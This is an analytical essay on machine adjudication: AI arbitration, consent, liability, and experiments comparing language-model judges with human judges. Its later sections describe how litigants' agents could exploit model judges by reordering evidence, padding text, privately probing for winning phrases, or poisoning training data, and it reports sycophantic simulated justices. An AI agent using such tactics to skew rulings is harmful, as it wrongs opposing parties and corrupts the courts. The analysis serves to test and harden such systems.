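Human reading is too expensive only in the $100,000 dispute, because there are too many pages. If the court limited each side to 90 pages, the judge could read everything in six hours, at a cost of $3,000. In the patent dispute, the parties could afford to pay someone to read everything if the papers stopped at 50,000 pages, but the court would still have to find a person with a year to spare, perhaps a specially appointed expert. For large disputes, the argument therefore supports limits, fees and better search tools more than machine judges.

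The case for letting machines decide is much stronger for high-volume, low-value claims. If collectors filed a million debt cases, spending 44 minutes on each would take about 370 judges, and even five minutes each would take more than 40. But instant default judgments would encourage collectors to file more cases.

A court could get much of the benefit of automation by letting software reject claims but not grant them. If a debt is plainly too old to sue over, or the collector has sent no proof of it, the software could return the claim with an explanation. The collector could then fix the claim or ask for a judge, so a collector that files many defective claims would have to deal with them before the court does. A person would still have to approve every judgment against someone who never responded.

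Delegation could also increase the number of filings in contested cases. Human judges lose patience with long papers, which gives agents a reason to stop. A machine judge that considered every page would remove that reason, so the court would still need to limit filings.

### What does consent mean in a standard contract?

When two construction companies choose the AI Arbitrator after a dispute begins, their consent is a good answer to many objections. Both know what the dispute is about, and either can insist on a traditional arbitration. If they prefer a quick, cheap decision to a careful one, a court seems to have little reason to stop them.

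Most people who agree to arbitration accept it as a condition of opening a bank account or starting a job. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, argues that AI adjudication is most likely to flourish in this kind of arbitration, more than in the courts. The AAA expects its tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

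Under the AAA's current rules, a party whose contract merely calls for AAA arbitration can refuse the AI version. But Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can also agree to the tool in advance, and a company could put that agreement in its standard terms. The rules in force when someone files the case apply, even if they have changed since the customer signed. A customer who agreed in 2026 to an AI draft with thorough human review could therefore get a much lighter review in a case filed in 2029, if the AAA had changed its rules by then.

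The slow start also shows why there will be pressure to weaken the consent requirement. Someone who owes money often gains from delay and has little reason to accept a faster process. If both sides really have to agree, machines may decide too few cases to relieve the courts. Putting consent in a standard contract solves that problem, because people sign it when they aren't thinking about a dispute.

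A fairer rule would require that both sides consent after the dispute begins, that they be told in a few sentences what the person reviewing the draft will read, and that either side can choose a human decision-maker at no extra cost. If the human option cost a worker another $1,000, many would accept the machine only because they couldn't afford a human. No form of consent can cover debtors who never respond.

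American law doesn't clearly settle whether parties can agree to a decision made without a human. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements as written. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that this requirement might support a machine-only award if the parties agreed to one, but that enforcement is questionable if no human signs off. Horton told the same outlet that a state ban on AI arbitration could conflict with the federal act.

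### Who answers for a wrong decision?

The AAA makes the human arbitrator "ultimately responsible" for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. But under its rules, the parties agree not to hold the AAA or the arbitrator liable for anything connected to the arbitration, and not to call either to testify. After the award, the arbitrator can fix a typing or calculation error but can't reconsider who should have won.

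Human judges usually can't be sued for bad decisions, and arbitrators have long had similar protection, because someone who feared a lawsuit from every loser could not decide independently. That makes sense for the arbitrator, but it is a weaker reason to protect the organization that chose the AI model, tested it and sells its use, because liability for a careless test would not pressure anyone to favor one side in a particular case.

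Parties who object to an arbitrator's use of AI may get no help from a court. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer alleged that an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024, before the AI Arbitrator existed. In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the challenge without deciding whether that was allowed, because the case raised no federal question and involved less than $75,000. Federal courts are therefore least likely to review the small claims that seem most suitable for machines. Some challenges could go to state court, but few people would pay a lawyer to contest a $2,000 award.

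Individual lawsuits are also a poor way to deal with an error that affects many people. Suppose the AAA discovers that its AI has misread a common payment clause in 40 awards. The losers have only ten business days to ask for a correction, and a misread clause doesn't qualify because it isn't a clerical error. Only the AAA knows about all 40 cases, so its rules should require it to tell the parties and offer each loser a new decision by a human arbitrator, at the AAA's expense.

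## How well do AI systems decide contested cases?

The AAA's AI Arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, so nobody can yet measure how often it makes mistakes. The evidence on how well AI systems decide cases comes from experiments. People disagree about the right answer in a contested case, so in most of these experiments researchers have to choose a substitute for it.

### An appeal that federal judges had already decided

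Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had 31 American federal judges decide a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case from the Yugoslavia tribunal. The four versions of the appeal varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same task. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like the model.

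Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so a single judge voting differently would shift a group's result by about 12 percentage points. The comparison also measures what influences a decision, not whether the decision is right.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they edited, attributes this to the model's architecture. A few failed prompts can't establish that architecture was the cause, since different training might have changed the result.

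Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the scenario involves a driver who gives a friend a ride and a friend who is hurt in an accident. The judge has to choose which state's law applies. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic each party was, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might require the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might require the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

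GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner explained that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual mistakes. According to passages of the paper quoted on the forum Hacker News, Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, although some other models did.

"Correct" here means following the doctrine as it reads on its face. Posner and Saran acknowledge that when the doctrine is a standard, a judge who departs from that reading may be using discretion the standard allows. The test also covered only one technical question, which a federal judge would often give to a clerk to research, and no opponent was trying to confuse the issue. An earlier paper had described the human version of the experiment, so GPT-5's training data may have included that description.

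### Is a stricter judge a better one?

A judge who ignores sympathy treats charming and surly defendants alike. Such a judge is predictable, and litigants gain nothing by looking respectable. On this view, the models did better than the judges.

Posner doubts it, because the law students were strict too and few people would want them as judges. Experienced judges may have learned when a rule produces a bad result. Posner also suggests that the models are strict because they learn from published opinions, which give the "official story" of why a judge ruled as they did and leave out other motives.

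The experiments can't fully settle whether judges depart from a rule out of wisdom. If they do, experienced judges who see the same facts should tend to depart in the same direction. Inconsistent results look more like noise, and factual mistakes are not wisdom. The follow-up therefore supports the models somewhat more than the war crimes appeal does, because the judges in the appeal responded consistently to sympathy.

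Strict rule-following is least useful when the rules don't settle a case. Eric Alston and William Lehr describe three such situations in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). A case can be new, as when two AI agents agree to a catering contract that neither owner has seen. The law can be imprecise, so that the judge knows the food came twenty minutes late but not whether that counts as "prompt" delivery. A case can also involve conflicting values that have no common measure. They conclude that judgment in these cases can't be reduced to computation.

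That conclusion is stronger than the three situations require. A current language model will give a reasoned answer about whether twenty minutes is prompt, and the answer may be as good as a judge's. These cases show more clearly that someone has to make a choice the law leaves open, and the public may want to know who made it. Posner himself prefers that a human "flip the coin" in a case that could go either way.

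### When the answer key is what judges did

Other studies treat human decisions as the right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. It used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. The models varied less than the judges did, and every model came closer to the average than the judges did.

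There is a sound argument for this benchmark. A model that always gave the judges' average sentence would, on average, be at least as close to the right sentence as a randomly chosen judge, whatever the right sentence is. But it would repeat any mistake the judges share. If three judges give four, six and eight years and the right sentence is four, one judge is right, while the model always gives six, which is two years too long. The study is therefore good evidence that models are consistent, but weaker evidence for its suggestion that they can be more accurate than judges.

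Predictions of a court's decisions can at least be checked against what the court decided. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every case argued in the Supreme Court's October 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects surprisingly well, but conventional measures overstated their performance. For example, if a court reverses 70% of the decisions it reviews, a program that always predicts "reversed" scores 70% without reading any of the cases.

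*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to simulating a whole lawsuit. Models play the judge, plaintiff and defendant in simulations of 100 real Chinese civil cases. The parties present evidence, object to each other's evidence and argue, and the judge can search a library of more than 17,000 legal provisions. After the main stages, a model summarizes the proceedings, and the judge later relies on that summary.

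Another model, Kimi-K2.5, then scored each simulated judgment against the real one, apparently out of ten, on the outcome, who was liable, the amounts, the legal basis and the handling of multiple claims. When Kimi also acted as the judge, the average score was 5.11 when it decided directly from the facts and only 5.19 when it held a simulated trial. With two other models as judge, the simulated trial raised the average by about 0.35 and 0.33.

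Chen and colleagues then changed one condition at a time in a subset of 30 cases.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Normal simulation | 5.47 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| Evidence in a different order | 5.09 |
| A much smaller model writes the summaries | 5.00 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 |
| Judge under pressure to close cases | 4.89 |
| Impatient judge | 4.66 |

Results score 0.91 points higher with a stronger plaintiff than with a stronger defendant, more than twice the largest gain from holding a trial at all. Chen and colleagues think a capable plaintiff helps because it states the claims and remedies more clearly. Plaintiffs may also have won most of the real cases, in which case anything that helped the plaintiff would move the result toward the real judgment. Either way, changing the advocates changed the judgments. The table covers only 30 cases and gives no margins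 of error, so its smaller differences may be due to chance.

A model, Kimi, graded how close each judgment was to the original, and Chen and colleagues report no check of those grades by human lawyers. A grader could favor judgments written in its own style, but Kimi did not obviously do so, since it gave another model, GLM, higher scores than it gave itself. Even a perfect grader would only measure agreement with one Chinese court, which may have been wrong.

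The simulated judge also received facts that the real court had already established. In the caterer's case, the judge would already know when the food arrived and would only have to decide what follows from it. Without these established facts, the score fell from 5.47 to 4.95.

### Jurors who react differently to the same speech

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) measured how much a defendant's statement changes AI verdicts, without scoring those verdicts against a right answer. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 deliberately debatable criminal cases, and a practicing lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models then played jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and reached more than 400,000 decisions, some with a statement from the defendant and some without. To make the verdicts comparable, a human expert ranked them from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

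Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts were equally severe with and without the statement. When a verdict did change, whether it became harsher or more lenient depended heavily on the model. The table shows four of the twenty models.

| Model | Lighter verdict after statement | Harsher verdict after statement | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | −0.55 |
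| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | +0.59 |

On average, speaking helped the defendant with five of the models and hurt with the other fifteen. Some simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt. For most models, a match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background mattered more than emotion or remorse. Models are therefore not strict formalists in every role, although a model told to play a juror with strong political views may behave differently from one told to apply the law.

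Unlike real jurors, the simulated jurors never discussed the case with each other, and every case was invented. But the differences between models matter for litigation between agents. A defendant who knows which model will decide the case would often do better to say nothing if it is Qwen3, but should probably speak if it is Gemini 3 Flash.

### Does a machine judge stay accurate when advocates adapt to it?

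None of these experiments let litigants learn from earlier results and change their approach. *LegalSim* trained one of its agents over hundreds of cases, but its simulated judge never reads an argument. The best available evidence measures particular weaknesses that an adapting advocate could use.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, separate the effect of an advocate's skill from the strength of the case. They chose 15 appeals on which human judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides, and other models decided which side should win. If, for example, a model ruled for the plaintiff 70% of the time when the plaintiff had the better advocate and 40% when the defendant did, the advocates would account for the 30-point gap, because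 the law and the facts would be the same.

Some gap is desirable, because a judge that no argument can persuade isn't considering what the parties say. But split appeals have no agreed answer, so this design can't show whether a persuaded judge moved closer to the right one. Earlier work that Suttle and Lillis cite found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade, which suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve.

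The order of the evidence should not affect a judgment of guilt, so any effect is an error. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect using six real Polish criminal cases, with either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence placed last. Two models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, in 720 trials for each combination of model and instructions. Both gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. The shift, estimated from the reported statistics, was roughly 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 for the newer GPT-5.2. Human participants, who included judges and lawyers, showed the same bias.

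Better instructions did not reliably reduce the shift. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its shift by about 0.3 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating from the case roughly doubled its shift, adding about 0.4 points. In court, the side that files a motion usually files the last paper on it, so an agent could gain a little by filing more motions. A court could largely remove this advantage by running the model twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and sending the case to a person if the results differ.

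AI judges may also favor longer answers. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues padded chatbot answers by repeating a list in different words. Two models preferred the padded version in 91% of tests, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. GPT-4 also chose its own answers about 10 percentage points more often than human raters did, though the researchers had too little data to be sure this was favoritism. These models are long out of date and were not judging lawsuits. If current models still favor text like their own, a party could benefit by using the same model as the court.

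A judge also has to notice when an argument makes no sense. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) built simulated Supreme Court justices to help lawyers practice. In some tests, the advocate suddenly conceded and began arguing for the other side, which a real justice would be expected to challenge. Human readers often found the simulated justices' questions realistic, but the models were sycophantic, going along with advocates when they should have pushed back, a flaw that simpler tests would have missed. This sycophancy is a further reason to doubt Volokh's proposal to choose machine judges by how persuasive their opinions are.

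Litigants might try to influence a model before a court adopts it. A speaker at Harvard Law School described research by Google scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending $60 on expired web domains. Changing the outcome of a particular kind of lawsuit would presumably be much harder.

### Can a debate between AI advocates help the judge?

Opposing advocates can also make a judge more accurate, which is the main idea behind the adversarial system. AI safety researchers study a version of this called debate, in which two capable models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. The researchers hope that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one.

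In the best-known experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Without help, human judges got 60% right and model judges 48%. After a debate, the figures rose to 88% and 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also helped the judges find the truth, so skilled advocates on both sides don't necessarily mislead a judge.

The experiment resembles a case in which the judge can't read 50,000 pages but hears both sides quote from them. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine, and a court could check quotations from its case files in the same way. But every question in the experiment had a known answer in the text, and the debaters were evenly matched, whereas a debtor without an agent has nobody to point out that a collector's quotation is misleading.

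Debate seems less useful when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found mixed results when they compared debate in that situation with letting the judge answer the question directly. Liu and colleagues describe a system that checks the reliability of each argument, because uncontrolled debate between models gave unstable predictions of court judgments. The accuracy of these predictions is again measured by agreement with past decisions.

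Human judges did better than model judges in Khan's experiment, with or without a debate. The models are old, so that ranking may no longer hold. Still, the experiment is encouraging for an arrangement in which AI agents argue, software checks their quotations, and a person decides.

### A thousand judges and one model

Two systems with the same error rate in a test can perform very differently once litigants adapt. Suppose collectors bring 10,000 debt cases, and 3,000 of the debts are too old to sue over. If a thousand human judges share the cases and each has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking the age of an old debt, they wrongly approve about 300.

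Now suppose one model decides all the cases. It judges a debt's age correctly unless the complaint lists recent "account activity", which may only mean that the collector moved the account between its own computers. If one in ten complaints lists such activity, the model also approves about 300 old debts, so both systems would look 97% accurate in a test.

A collector's agent that files thousands of cases can detect that complaints with the line do better, and add it to all of them. The model then approves all 3,000 old debts. The same line might fool some human judges, but others would ask what the activity was, and the collector can't choose its judge. Errors that depend on one shared weakness, called correlated errors, make a small flaw much more valuable to find.

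Finding a phrase that helps an agent win takes many attempts. If a phrase raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, an agent needs results from about 1,600 cases with the phrase and 1,600 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large debt collector may have enough cases to do this, unlike a debtor with only one. An agent with access to the model that decides the cases could run the whole test privately in an afternoon, without filing anything.

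Correlated error alone is not a reason to reject machine judges, because a single system needs only one repair, as with government agencies. A court could hire agents to attack the model before using it, fix whatever they find, and rerun all 10,000 cases overnight.

But the court has to find the flaw first. If the collector files 100 cases a day and 30 of them involve old debts, a flaw that lasts 90 days produces 2,700 wrong judgments. Repairs can also cause new problems, as the instruction that doubled GPT-5.2's sensitivity to order shows. The court would therefore have to repeat its earlier tests after every change.

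A court could also assign each case at random to one of several unrelated models, much as courts often assign human judges. Agents could not then tailor their arguments to one model's weaknesses, and Wu's results suggest that a tactic that works on one model may backfire on another. But two people with identical cases might get different results, which would reduce the consistency that makes machine judges attractive.

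### What would a convincing trial need?

A good test would give the model the complete files of closed cases that it could not have seen in training. Researchers would have to remove the original ruling and the findings of fact from each file. Summaries taken from a judge's opinion would not work, because the judge has already sorted out the facts. The test should include cases in which witnesses contradict each other.

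The original ruling alone is a poor standard for grading a model's decisions. If a judge and a model are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in only 82% of cases with two possible outcomes. A model that copied the judge's mistakes would score higher. A better standard would be the majority decision of three new judges who each read the full file and decide the case independently. If they are also right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Their disagreements would show how much of the dispute is open to reasonable judgment.

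In the next and most important step, agents for each side would rewrite the court papers using the same evidence, after practicing against the model as often as a large litigant could. The researchers would swap the advocates between sides, change the order of the papers, and give some cases a strong agent on only one side. Human judges would also decide a sample of the rewritten cases, since the same tactics might mislead them. The researchers would measure how far accuracy falls after the agents adapt, and whether it falls more for people or for models.

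The researchers would need roughly 700 cases to reliably distinguish 90% accuracy from 85%. At the earlier estimates of judge time and cost, having three judges decide 700 cases would cost about $770,000 for debt cases and about $9.4 million for ordinary contract cases. That is a lot for a research project but little for a court system considering handing over thousands of decisions. The human judges' work on rewritten cases would cost extra.

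The company that sells the model should not run the trial. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* describes a proposal for independent public bodies to test legal AI, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology as one candidate. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where courts could try out leading models. This would suit the trial because closed files often contain private information that a court can't simply send to an AI company. The court should keep some of the cases secret for later tests. Otherwise, agents will learn to pass the trial and the model won't learn to resist them.
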